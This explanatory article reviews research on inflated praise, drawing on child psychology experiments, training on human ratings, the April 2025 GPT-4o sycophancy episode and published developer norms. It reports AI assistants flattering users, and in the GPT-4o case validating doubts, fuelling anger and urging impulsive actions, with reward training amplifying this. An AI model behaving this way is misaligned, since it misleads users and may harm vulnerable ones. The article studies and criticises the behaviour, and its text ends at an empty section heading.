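# Inflated praise from AI assistants and its uneven effects on vulnerable users

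## What inflated praise is and why assistants give it

AI assistants are general-purpose systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that people talk to in ordinary language. People ask them for feedback on essays, code, business plans and personal decisions, and often get more praise than the work merits. Psychologists had already studied inflated praise from parents and teachers. Their experiments, most of them with children, suggest that the effect depends on the recipient's self-esteem. Inflated praise may discourage people with low self-esteem, but may leave people with high self-esteem unharmed or even motivate them.

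Suppose a user pastes in a draft cover letter for a job at a garden centre. The letter is competent but a little long, and it leaves its best point, two years of running a school allotment, to the last paragraph. An assistant could modestly reply that the letter is clear and that the allotment belongs nearer the top. If it inflated its praise, it would open with "This is an incredibly compelling letter" and then give the same advice.

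The advice is identical, but the inflated reply also sets a standard. A user who doubts their own writing may wonder whether the next letter can be incredibly compelling too, and put off writing it. A more confident user may take the same words as a reason to apply for a better job. These effects are conjecture for adults writing cover letters, but Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues tested inflated praise on children. In *That’s not Just Beautiful—That’s Incredibly Beautiful!*, they found that adding the word "incredibly" to a note about a child's drawing changed which drawings the child chose to attempt next.

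### Kinds of praise

*The Praise Paradox* (Brummelman, Crocker and Bushman, 2016) defines praise as an explicit, positive verbal evaluation of another person's products, actions or traits, based on the evaluator's own subjective standards. This excludes putting a child's painting on the fridge and giving a mark on a standardised test. Telling a user "Your code is elegant" is praise, but telling them it passes all twelve tests is reporting a result.

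Praise is inflated when it contains an adverb such as "incredibly" or an adjective such as "perfect" that signals a very positive evaluation. For example, "You made an incredibly beautiful drawing" is inflated, while "You made a beautiful drawing" is modest. The threshold is lower than the word "inflated" suggests, since the researchers who coined this definition classed "Very good!" as inflated and "Good!" as modest. The test is easy to apply because it depends only on wording. Two coders who sorted adults' praise this way reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.97, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

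Excessive praise is harder to identify because it depends on whether the praise is stronger than the contribution and its context warrant, however it is worded. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a formula in *Sycophantic Praise*. They add up the intensity of all the praise in a reply to get *P*, then estimate the warranted amount, *W*. *W* rises with the gap between the quality of the user's contribution and the ability expected of that user, up to a ceiling. The excess is max(0, *P* − *W*), so a reply with too little praise scores zero. Under this measure, "Great job working through the problem!" suits a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum, but similar enthusiasm is excessive for an engineer who has done the same.

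Inflated and excessive praise often coincide, but either can occur alone. Calling a flawless proof "perfect" uses inflated wording but may be accurate. Vennemeyer and colleagues give the example of an assistant calling a shallow piece of moral reasoning "thoughtful and well-reasoned", which is excessive even without an intensifier. Excess is also more open to dispute. When two teachers with more than 30 years in the classroom judged the same replies for excessive praise, their kappa was 0.58, and their agreement with the researchers averaged 0.45. Most of the psychological evidence concerns inflated wording, while the usual complaint about assistants is that their praise is excessive.

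Praise also differs in its target. Person praise evaluates who someone is ("You're great"), process praise what they did or how they did it ("You did a great job"), and outcome praise the thing they produced ("That is a strong argument"). Any of these can be modest or inflated, as these possible replies to the cover letter illustrate:

| Target | Modest | Inflated |
|---|---|---|
| Person | "You're a good writer." | "You're an incredible writer." |
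| Process | "You organised this well." | "You organised this perfectly." |
| Outcome | "This is a clear letter." | "This is an incredibly compelling letter." |

### Praise, agreement and sympathy

Researchers usually discuss excessive praise as a form of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to please the user by agreeing, validating or flattering more than is warranted. An assistant can do one of these without the others. It could call a user's cover letter brilliant while disagreeing about its length, or agree that the letter is ready to send without praising it. Emotional validation also differs from praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues contrast "I understand why you feel that way", which acknowledges a feeling without evaluating anything, with "That is a brilliant insight".

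Ordinary readers seem to distinguish flattery from agreement and excitement. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people in three samples read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings fell into three clusters: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (which included excessive flattery) and excitement. The clusters overlapped only partly, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.62 in one sample. Readers tended to think well of chatbots that sounded excited and badly of obsequious ones, so a developer could plausibly cut flattery and keep a warm tone. Most studies of sycophancy measure agreement, so their results may not hold for praise.

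### Self-esteem and how to read the experiments

Self-esteem is how satisfied someone is with themselves as a person. This judgement is subjective and may have little to do with competence, so a skilled writer can have low self-esteem. The most familiar measure for adults is the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, whose ten statements include "On the whole, I am satisfied with myself" and "At times I think I am no good at all". According to UBC Sauder's *Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale*, it measures feeling "good enough" rather than feeling superior. Respondents mark how strongly they agree with each statement. Each answer earns 0 to 3 points, with negative statements scored in reverse, so the total runs from 0 to 30.

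In the drawing experiment, Brummelman and colleagues measured children's self-esteem with a six-item questionnaire, which included items such as "Some kids are happy with themselves as a person", and averaged the answers on a scale from 0 to 3. The mean was 2.40, with a standard deviation of 0.40. A child one standard deviation below the mean still scored 2.0, above the scale's midpoint of 1.5. "Low self-esteem" in such studies means low compared with the other participants, and rarely means that a child dislikes themselves.

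The statistical term "interaction" recurs in this literature. It means that the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, if inflated praise led people with low self-esteem to choose easier tasks and people with high self-esteem to choose harder ones, the average might show no effect, even though praise had changed many people's choices.

Brummelman and colleagues asked 712 adults to write praise for imaginary children. Inflated wording made up 33% of the praise for children with low self-esteem and 18% for children with high self-esteem, an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.46. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation; by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. It measures how large a difference is, not how confident one can be that it exists.

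Preregistration means researchers publicly record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they analyse the data, so they cannot present a chance finding as a prediction. For example, in *You did incredibly well!*, Schoneveld and Brummelman (2023) registered the hypothesis that teachers would praise poorer pupils more often overall, and had to report that the data did not support it. They labelled their unplanned analyses as exploratory.

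### How training on ratings can reward flattery

Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that an assistant doesn't have the ulterior motive that a human flatterer usually has. They trace its sycophancy to training data, training objectives and design choices. The best-studied of these causes is training on human ratings.

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then fine-tune it on examples of good replies. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a separate reward model, which gives any reply a score *r*. In the standard version, the probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B is σ(*r*A − *r*B), where σ is the logistic function. Developers then adjust the assistant to make high-scoring replies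 more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting behaviour.

Assistants can learn to flatter from raters' choices. Suppose that flattering and plain replies to the cover letter are equally useful, but raters pick the flattering one 55% of the time. To match those choices, the reward model has to score flattering replies higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how training on such rewards changes the assistant. Ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each reply by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the reply's reward and β is how hard developers push for reward, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the assistant flattered in 20% of replies at the start, it would flatter in about 41% at β = 5 and 65% at β = 10. These values are only illustrative, but they show how a slight preference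 among raters can make an assistant flatter much more often.

The theorem behind this arithmetic applies to any behaviour that can be scored in a reply. Training makes the behaviour more common exactly when it correlates with a higher reward weight *e*^(β*r*) among the starting model's replies. Those replies must also vary in how much they show the behaviour, so if the starting model almost never flatters, there is little flattery for training to amplify.

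Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on agreement with mistaken users. For each question they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies earned the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, and the corrections did on the rest. Selecting the top-scoring reply from increasingly large pools increased agreement on the first group of questions and reduced it on the second. These were factual questions, where raters can reward a correct answer. Raters have no correct answer to check a cover letter against, so it seems likely that they would reward pleasing wording more readily there, although the experiment did not test praise.

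*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, an early analysis by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), suggested that raters slightly favour replies that please them. The researchers labelled 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features and found that a match with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which reply raters chose. Raters also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Another test in the paper was closer to praise. In it, five assistants of the time gave warmer feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions when the user claimed to like them or to have written them.

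Newer evidence makes the ratings explanation look incomplete. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far replies in three large collections of human ratings validated the user. Ties were the most common result. Otherwise, raters chose the more validating reply about 59% of the time in two collections and 52% in the third, which drew its raters from five countries. The preference was often strongest when the user was right, including about their own actions and work. When users made unverifiable claims about their own work, raters in two collections still leaned towards validation, while those in the third leaned slightly against it.

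Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too strong to say that raters generally like flattery and models learn it from them. That seems right, but even a weak preference in the ratings could still teach models to flatter. The 55% in the example above is within the range they found, though real replies also differ in quality. A model trained on ratings that reward deserved validation may also learn to validate users whether or not they deserve it.

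They also found two other sources of pressure. Developers now use AI models as judges in training. When the judges' grading instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness, a small model's rate of inappropriate agreement ended about three percentage points higher than when the instructions de-emphasised those values. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate by about seven points across 14 models. Both figures measure agreement broadly, including endorsement of a user's view of themselves, and neither isolates praise.

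### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of flattery in a deployed assistant is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

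Users quickly noticed the flattery. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, complained of "absurd, unearned praise" and of a model that called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the withdrawn update "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

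In its later account, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company relied on the evaluation and trial results and launched the update. The trial had much the same weakness as the thumbs-up button, since both recorded whether people liked a reply at the time, when they may well like flattery. OpenAI afterwards committed to testing for sycophancy before release and to letting behavioural problems block a launch.

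Complaints continued after the withdrawal. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025 in which ChatGPT users described replies that opened with "Beautiful", "Perfect" or "Absolutely phenomenal question". Such posts cannot show how common such praise was, but Vennemeyer and colleagues later tested four models and found excessive praise in 12 to 32% of replies, depending on the model.

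OpenAI said it would steer the model away from sycophancy for everyone, and also give users more control, because one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. These remedies are in tension, and they reflect a disagreement about what an assistant should do. Some people think it should praise the same work in the same terms, whoever wrote it. Others want it to adjust its praise to the person, for instance by leaving out "incredibly" for someone with low self-esteem. Still others would let users set how much praise they receive.

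## The two experiments behind the concern

The worry that praise can harm people with low self-esteem rests largely on two experiments with Dutch children, which the psychologist Eddie Brummelman and overlapping teams of colleagues published in 2014. The drawing experiment varied how strong the praise was. A supposed painter praised children's drawings with or without the word "incredibly", and the children then chose easy or difficult figures to copy. The game experiment varied whether the praise was for the child or for what the child did. Children read either "you're great" or "you did a great job" before they won or lost a computer game. The two experiments had different results, and the difference matters for how an assistant should praise.

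### The painter's note

Brummelman and colleagues ran the drawing experiment at NEMO, a science museum in the Netherlands, with 240 visitors aged 8 to 12. They chose late childhood because children that age can already report their self-esteem and tend to treat feedback as a standard to meet next time.

Each child filled in the six-item self-esteem questionnaire and then copied *Wild Roses*, a painting by Vincent van Gogh. In a video message, a man introduced himself as a professional painter who would look at the drawing. He was not a real painter, and nobody judged the drawings. The experimenter carried each drawing out of the room and came back two minutes later with a handwritten note. Children were randomly assigned to receive a note that read "You made an incredibly beautiful drawing!", one that read "You made a beautiful drawing!", or one that did not mention the drawing's quality.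 All three notes said the painter would keep the drawing at his studio, so even children who got no praise received a friendly message. The experimenter did not know which note a child had received or how the child had scored on self-esteem.

The children were then told they would draw more pictures and could choose which ones. They saw four pairs of abstract line drawings, each with a complex and a simple version. The experimenter said of the complex ones that "you might make many mistakes, but you'll definitely learn a lot too", and that the simple ones would bring few mistakes and little learning. Challenge seeking, or choosing a harder task that one can learn from over an easier one, was measured by the number of complex drawings a child picked. Scores ranged from 0 to 4 and averaged 2.07.

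Neither praise nor self-esteem had an average effect on these choices, but the effect of praise depended on self-esteem (*F*(2, 234) = 4.49, *p* = .012, partial η² = .04). If there were no real interaction between the two, chance alone would produce one at least this strong about 12 times in 1,000 (the *p*-value). The interaction accounted for about 4% of the variation in choices that the other terms in the analysis left unexplained (partial η²), which is conventionally considered between a small and a medium effect.

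Brummelman and colleagues then looked at how self-esteem related to choices under each note:

| Painter's note | Change in complex figures chosen per extra point of self-esteem | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| "incredibly beautiful" | +0.65 | .039 |
| "beautiful" | −0.72 | .037 |
| No praise | −0.17 | .645 |

Children with lower self-esteem chose fewer complex figures than children with higher self-esteem after inflated praise, but more after modest praise. Without praise, self-esteem made no detectable difference. The standard deviation on the self-esteem questionnaire was 0.40, so a full point is a large gap. For each standard deviation increase in self-esteem, the number of complex figures chosen after inflated praise rose by about 0.55 relative to the number chosen after modest praise.

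These slopes compare different children who received the same note. Choosing what to write on the note requires knowing how similar children would respond to different wordings. The researchers addressed this by finding the levels of self-esteem at which inflated and modest praise led to reliably different choices. Compared with modest praise, inflated praise reduced challenge seeking among children whose self-esteem was more than 1.3 standard deviations below the mean, and increased it among those more than 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. Between those points, there was no reliable difference between the two kinds of praise.

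On the questionnaire's scale of 0 to 3, the lower boundary is a score of about 1.9 and the upper one 2.6. If scores followed a bell curve, about 10% of children would fall in the low region and 31% in the high one, though the true shares may differ because the mean was near the top of the scale. With about 80 children per note, the low region probably held only about eight in each group, so the estimate for them relies heavily on a straight line fitted to everyone else. At the lower boundary, the estimated loss is roughly two-thirds of a figure out of four.

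The boundaries also come from comparing inflated praise only with modest praise. Brummelman and colleagues did not report whether children with low self-esteem chose fewer complex figures after inflated praise than after no praise. The gap could have arisen because "incredibly beautiful" discouraged these children, because "beautiful" encouraged them, or both. Modest wording is the better choice either way for an adult who is going to praise a drawing, but the distinction matters more to someone deciding whether to say anything at all.

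### How strong the drawing result is

The slopes for inflated and modest praise both have *p*-values just under .05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and either could have risen above it if a few children had made different choices. The experiment offers better evidence that self-esteem changes how children respond to the two wordings than it does for either slope alone. The slopes differ by 1.37, and the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.46 for that difference, which gives a *p*-value of about .003.

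The self-esteem questionnaire was also fairly imprecise. Its Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to the different items go together, was .64 in the museum, and researchers often look for at least .70. The same six items reached .73 in the game experiment and .78 in a study of families at home. Random error in a questionnaire usually makes an interaction harder to detect rather than creating one, so the low alpha is not a reason to think the effect is spurious. But the questionnaire will have scored some children too high or too low, so the boundaries at 1.3 and 0.5 standard deviations are less exact than they look.

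Age predicted choices more strongly than anything to do with praise. Older children picked more complex figures (*r* = .33), but controlling for age did not change the results. The effect came from one sentence of praise from a stranger. Brummelman and colleagues suggest that repeated praise might have larger and longer-lasting effects, but they did not test this.

### Praise before a loss

The idea that it matters what is praised is older than the research on inflated wording. *Person Versus Process Praise and Criticism* (Kamins and Dweck, 1999) tested whether judging a child as a person, even favourably, could teach the child that their worth depends on doing well. Other experiments found that children who were told "You're so smart!" avoided challenging tasks and gave up sooner after a failure, while children praised for their effort persisted. *On Feeding Those Hungry for Praise* (Brummelman,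 Thomaes and colleagues, 2014) asked whether person praise is especially risky for children with low self-esteem.

The researchers recruited 313 children aged 8 to 13 from five Dutch primary schools. Several days after completing the self-esteem questionnaire, each child sat in a quiet room at school and played an online reaction-time game called *Go!*, supposedly against a pupil from another school. The researchers told the children that the game's webmaster was watching over the internet, because shame tends to involve exposure to other people. Neither the opponent nor the webmaster existed, and a computer controlled everything.

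After a practice round, a fake webcam showed an adult of the child's own sex typing a message. Some children read "Wow, you're great!", which is person praise. Others read "Wow, you did a great job!", which is process praise, and the rest read nothing about their performance. Both forms of praise contain "wow" and "great", so they differ in target but hardly in strength. The next round was rigged, and the researchers had decided at random who would win. Before and after the game, children rated how ashamed, stupid, ridiculous, humiliated and foolish they felt, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). The averages were:

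| Message | Result | Shame before | Shame after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're great" | Lost | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| "You did a great job" | Lost | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| No praise | Lost | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| "You're great" | Won | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| "You did a great job" | Won | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| No praise | Won | 0.51 | 0.33 |

Among the children who lost, shame rose clearly only in those who had received person praise ("you're great"; *d* = 0.46, *p* = .003). The change was negligible after process praise (*d* = 0.01) and small and not significant without praise (*d* = 0.16). After adjusting for initial shame, children given person praise ended up more ashamed than those given process praise (*d* = 0.49) or none (*d* = 0.55). Unlike the drawing experiment, this one therefore showed that person praise was worse than no praise. The shame was mild, however, and even the most ashamed group averaged less than 1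 on a scale that went up to 4.

Self-esteem changed the size of this effect. The three-way interaction between person praise, losing and self-esteem was significant (*t*(295) = 2.99, *p* = .003, β = .25). Among the 55 children who had read "you're great" and then lost, a child one standard deviation lower in self-esteem felt about 0.45 standard deviations more shame (*p* < .001). The other five groups showed no reliable link between self-esteem and shame. The analysis controlled for shame before the game, so the result does not simply reflect a general tendency for children with low self-esteem to feel more shame.

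These results are statistically stronger than the slopes in the drawing experiment, although the shame questionnaire (alpha = .67 after the game) was only slightly more reliable than the self-esteem questionnaire used in the museum. The researchers also tried to measure aggression by letting children blast their opponent with noise, but they set those data aside because many children had not understood that the opponent would hear the noise.

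Person praise increased shame after a loss on average, and there was no sign in the experiment that it helped children with high self-esteem. Replacing it with process praise would have spared some children and done the others little harm, at least as far as shame goes. The choice is harder with inflated praise, because it discouraged the least confident children but seems to have encouraged the more confident ones. Neither experiment tested praise that was both inflated and about the person, such as "You're an incredible artist", and the two measured different outcomes. Brummelman and colleagues did not measure shame in the museum or offer a choice of task after the game.

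### Who receives the riskier praise

Both papers also examined how adults praise children. The researchers described six imaginary children who had just done something, such as make a drawing, and asked adults to write what they would say. Three of the children had high self-esteem ("Lisa usually likes the kind of person she is") and three had low self-esteem ("Sarah is often unhappy with herself"). The descriptions did not suggest that either group had done better.

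The study of inflated praise produced the gap mentioned earlier, 33% for children with low self-esteem against 18% for the others. Ohio State University's press release *When Being Called 'Incredibly Good' is Bad for Children* (2014) rounded this up to "twice as much". Nearly all the adults were women and most were parents, but teachers showed the same tendency as parents. Person praise followed a similar pattern in a separate group of 357 parents, making up 30% of responses to children with low self-esteem and 14% of responses to children with high self-esteem (*d* = 0.49). These parents were no more likely to withhold praise from one group than from the other, but they gave children with low self-esteem less process praise (*d* = 0.21) and fewer remarks such as "Beautiful drawing!" (*d* = 0.23).

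Because people may speak to their own child differently than they write to an imaginary one, Brummelman and colleagues visited 114 families with a child aged 7 to 11. A parent, usually the mother, gave the child 12 arithmetic exercises with a stopwatch and a score sheet, while the research assistants waited outside and a camera recorded the session. In about five minutes, parents praised their child about six times on average, and a quarter of that praise was inflated, the same share as in the written responses.

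Children with lower self-esteem received more inflated praise (*r* = −.23, *p* = .015). This link held when the researchers controlled for the amount of modest praise and the number of right answers. In that analysis, a child one point lower on the self-esteem scale received 0.86 more inflated remarks, a sizeable difference given that the average session contained only about 1.6. Children with lower self-esteem also got slightly fewer answers right, which might have led their parents to console them, but the number of right answers did not predict inflated praise.

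The home study doesn't show whether parents inflate their praise because a child seems insecure or whether years of inflated praise made the child insecure. Adults' responses to imaginary children support the first explanation, because the researchers controlled the child's self-esteem. Both may still be true, and in *The Praise Paradox* Brummelman and colleagues combine them into a downward spiral. An adult tries to cure a child's low self-esteem with person praise or inflated praise. After a setback, the child feels less worthy and less motivated, so the adult praises more.

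They also explain why adults might never notice the harm. A child who hears "You're great!" probably smiles and sits up straighter, which rewards the adult for saying it. The shame or avoidance comes later, when the child struggles, and by then nobody connects it with the praise. This fits the results of the game, where children who won felt less ashamed whichever message they had read. An adult who saw only successes would have seen nothing wrong with person praise. Thumbs-up ratings of an assistant's replies have the same limitation.

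The spiral remains a hypothesis. The evidence covers two of its links separately. Adults choose riskier praise for children with low self-esteem, and such praise can have worse short-term effects on those children. Neither paper followed the same adults and children over time, and feeling ashamed minutes after losing a game is very different from a lasting drop in self-esteem.

### Why "incredibly" might discourage a child

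To explain the drawing result, Brummelman and colleagues argue that children infer from praise what the evaluator is likely to expect next time, and that "incredibly beautiful" sets a higher standard than "beautiful". In their account, a child's reaction to that standard depends on self-esteem. People with high self-esteem tend towards self-promotion and look for opportunities to show what they can do, while people with low self-esteem tend towards self-protection and avoid situations that might expose a weakness. For a child with low self-esteem, a simple figure is the safe choice, because a bad copy of a complex one would show that the first drawing had been a fluke.

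*The Praise Paradox* opens with an example from a parenting book. When a 12-year-old girl reaches the third level of a video game, her father tells her that she is an expert with perfect coordination. She stops playing because she thinks she got there by luck and would rather quit while she is ahead.

The same explanation also fits the slope for modest praise. Calling a drawing just "beautiful" sets a standard that an insecure child can imagine meeting, so a complex figure feels less risky, but it may give a confident child too little reason to try something harder. Accounting for both slopes makes the explanation more attractive than one that covers only the harm, but the researchers designed the experiment with this theory in mind and measured neither of its steps. They did not ask children what the painter would expect of the next drawing, and they acknowledge that they did not measure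 self-protection. Six years later, Corpus and Good (2020), in *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation Revisited*, still wrote that inflated praise discourages these children "presumably" because it implies an impossibly high standard.

The researchers tested two rival explanations. Children with low self-esteem might find inflated praise insincere because it clashes with how they see themselves. Or they might infer that anyone who praised such a drawing so highly must expect little of them. After choosing their figures, the children rated how honest, serious, credible and sincere the note was, and whether the painter thought they could draw well. Children found all three notes equally sincere, whatever their self-esteem. Neither kind of praise led them to think the painter had a low opinion of their ability.

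This counts against both rival explanations but does not rule them out. The children gave their ratings after making their choice, so the ratings may not capture what they thought on first reading the note. With about 80 children per note, the study could also have missed a small difference. The researchers limit their conclusion about sincerity, suggesting that praise clashes with a person's self-image only when both concern the same thing. A child who is unhappy with themselves in general can still believe that they draw well, and calling their drawing "incredibly beautiful" would not contradict that belief.

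Disbelief may therefore matter more when someone doubts the skill being praised. Brummelman gives an example in *The delicate art of raising children's self-esteem*, an article on the child development website BOLD. A teacher told him about a boy whose family had lavished praise on his drawings. The boy said that he was not an amazing drawer and that, whatever his mother told him, he knew others were better. One anecdote proves little, but the boy did not believe the praise, and disbelief is the explanation that the museum data seemed to count against.

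### Why "you're great" might lead to shame

Brummelman and colleagues propose two mechanisms for the results of the game experiment. The first is conditional regard, or approval that depends on success. A child who reads "you're great" after playing well may conclude that the webmaster values them for playing well, and expect that approval to disappear when they lose. The second is self-blame. Praise of the person draws attention to the self, so a child is more likely to explain a loss with "I'm no good" than with "I was too slow that time". Both mechanisms should produce the most shame in children with low self-esteem, who tend to become preoccupied with themselves and to assume that other people's approval depends on achievement.

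Conditional regard and self-blame predict the same result, and the researchers measured neither, so the experiment can't show which is at work. The researchers did suggest how to tell them apart. "You're great, no matter what" should be harmless if conditional regard is the cause, while turning the child's attention back to the task after the praise should help if the cause is self-blame.

Research on conditional regard in other settings gives the first mechanism some indirect support. In *Unconditional Regard Buffers Children's Negative Self-Feelings*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) asked 247 secondary-school pupils to write for 15 minutes about a time they had made a mistake or done something stupid. Some wrote about a peer who had still valued them afterwards, some about a peer who had valued them less, and some about a peer who hardly knew them. Three weeks later the pupils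 received their report cards. In the two groups that had not recalled unconditional regard, pupils with lower grades felt more shame, insecurity and similar feelings. The link was much weaker, and not statistically significant, in the group that had recalled it.

Feeling valued regardless of performance therefore seems to soften a setback. The theory about person praise also implies that reminders of *conditional* regard should make a setback worse. But pupils who had written about a peer who valued them less after a mistake reacted to low grades in the same way as those who had written about a near-stranger (*p* = .86). Perhaps teenagers already assume that their classmates' approval is conditional, so a reminder adds nothing. Also, nobody in this experiment received praise.

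Wouters, Thomaes and colleagues (2018), in *How does Conditional Regard Impact Well-being and Eagerness to Learn?*, manipulated conditional regard. They gave 131 first-year psychology students a memory task and a false score of 15 or 5 out of 20. With half the students, the experimenter made her appreciation depend on the score. She told those with the high score that she had liked working with them especially because they had done so well, and told those with the low score that she had honestly expected a lot more. She simply thanked the other half for taking part.

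Conditional regard magnified the rise in positive feelings after success and the fall after failure. It had no detectable effect on negative feelings, self-esteem or willingness to do more memory training. The lack of effect on negative feelings fits poorly with the theory, since shame is a negative feeling and increased in the game experiment. However, the students were older than the children in the game, and the experimenter showed her approval or disappointment only after the result, whereas the webmaster's praise came before it. Wouters and colleagues also suspect that a single remark may be too weak to change self-esteem, and that a teacher or parent might have had more influence than a student experimenter.

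Long-term evidence is consistent with the theory but comes from research on parenting in general. In a June 2026 update to his article for BOLD, Brummelman cites a 2023 meta-analysis which found that children whose parents value them conditionally base their self-esteem more on meeting outside standards and are more likely to have depressive symptoms. Valuing a child conditionally, for example by withdrawing affection after a bad grade, is harsher than telling a child "you're great".

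In his doctoral thesis, *I'm incredible—or am I?*, Brummelman (2015) also proposes a single explanation for both experiments. He argues that person praise and inflated praise both pressure children to keep demonstrating their worth. *The Praise Paradox* calls the resulting aims self-validation goals, which lead a child to treat each task as a test of their worth, avoid it if they might fail, and feel worthless if they do. This would explain why one kind of praise led to avoidance and the other to shame. But neither experiment measured such goals, and the two results could just as well have separate causes.

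If adults react as these children did, what an assistant could safely say depends on which explanation is right. If the harm comes from the raised standard, the assistant would only need to drop the inflated wording, and could tell the cover letter's author "You're a good writer" without much risk. If the harm comes from conditional regard, that modest sentence is risky too, and the applicant would be hurt when the garden centre turned them down. In that case, "You organised this well" would be a safer compliment.

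## The case for one standard of praise for all users

The simplest response to these experiments is to stop inflating praise for anyone. An assistant would judge work by the same standard whoever sent it, and describe its merits in modest, specific and truthful words. It would not have to guess which users have low self-esteem. Developers would not have to settle why "incredibly beautiful" and "you're great" had the effects they did, because the assistant would avoid both kinds of praise.

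In the cover letter example, the inflated reply called the letter "incredibly compelling" before giving its advice. Under a single standard, the assistant might write this instead:

> "Your two years running the school allotment are the best part of this letter, because they show a garden centre that you can look after plants and keep a project going. I would open with them, because a busy manager may not reach the last paragraph, where they are now."

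The applicant learns from the new reply which feature of the letter works, why it works and what the main fault is. They can check each point against the letter and reuse what works in the next one, which they could not do with only "incredibly compelling" to go on.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

The two companies' published norms come close to this position. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, has a rule headed "Don't be sycophantic". The assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them". When someone asks for a critique, it should act as "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". By default, OpenAI also forbids white lies, even those that would make a user feel better.

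Each rule in the Model Spec has a level of authority, which determines what can override it. Only explicit instructions can override the rules on sycophancy and honesty. Warmth and formality are "guidelines", a lower level that the assistant can adjust based on context alone, such as a casual greeting. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". In OpenAI's own products, personalisation may not override anything above a guideline. An assistant may therefore speak more gently when it notices that a user is nervous, but it may not tell them that a weak letter is strong.

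In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who lacks confidence has been drawing for a while and says they are still bad at faces. OpenAI rejects the reply "I bet you're better than you think" as overly optimistic and therefore unhelpful. It prefers telling the user that faces are hard to draw and suggesting they practise one feature at a time.

Another example shows how much praise the rule still allows. A user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating McDonald's in a hotel room. The approved and rejected replies both compliment it warmly, and the approved one calls the moment "unique and evocative". OpenAI rejects the other because it doesn't mention that the poem departs from the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. A more exacting reply would have specified that the second line has three syllables and the third has seven. In practice, OpenAI's rule seems to discourage leaving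 out faults more than it discourages generous praise.

OpenAI has since updated the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026, but the descriptions of these updates in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the sycophancy rule. The December update added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) justifies by teenagers' different developmental needs. OpenAI's norms therefore differ by age, although its summary of the teenage principles is about dangers such as self-harm, not praise.

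Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". It asks Claude to be tactful without being dishonest, and counts deliberately vague answers meant to placate people as a breach of honesty. This implies that Claude can word a criticism kindly but shouldn't hide it, which is much the same distinction as in OpenAI's rules.

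Anthropic applied a similar standard when it measured sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic says its automatic classifier looked for "praise proportional to the merit of ideas" and for frankness "regardless of what a person wants to hear" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. To reduce the problem, Anthropic had Claude write pairs of replies to invented relationship scenarios and had a separate instance of Claude grade how well the replies followed the constitution.

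Some researchers outside the companies would go further. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners before drawing up the design code in *EUDAIMONIA*. It bars an assistant from directing "unsolicited praise, flattery, or compliments" at users, unless an informed adult chooses otherwise. The 26 models they tested broke this rule in 54% of the relevant checks. That figure overstates how often flattery occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers chose or rewrote messages to provoke violations, but it does show that models still flatter readily. Written rules don't always prevent flattery. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the GPT-4o update as a case where a model broke its developer's own rule.

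### Honesty and equal treatment

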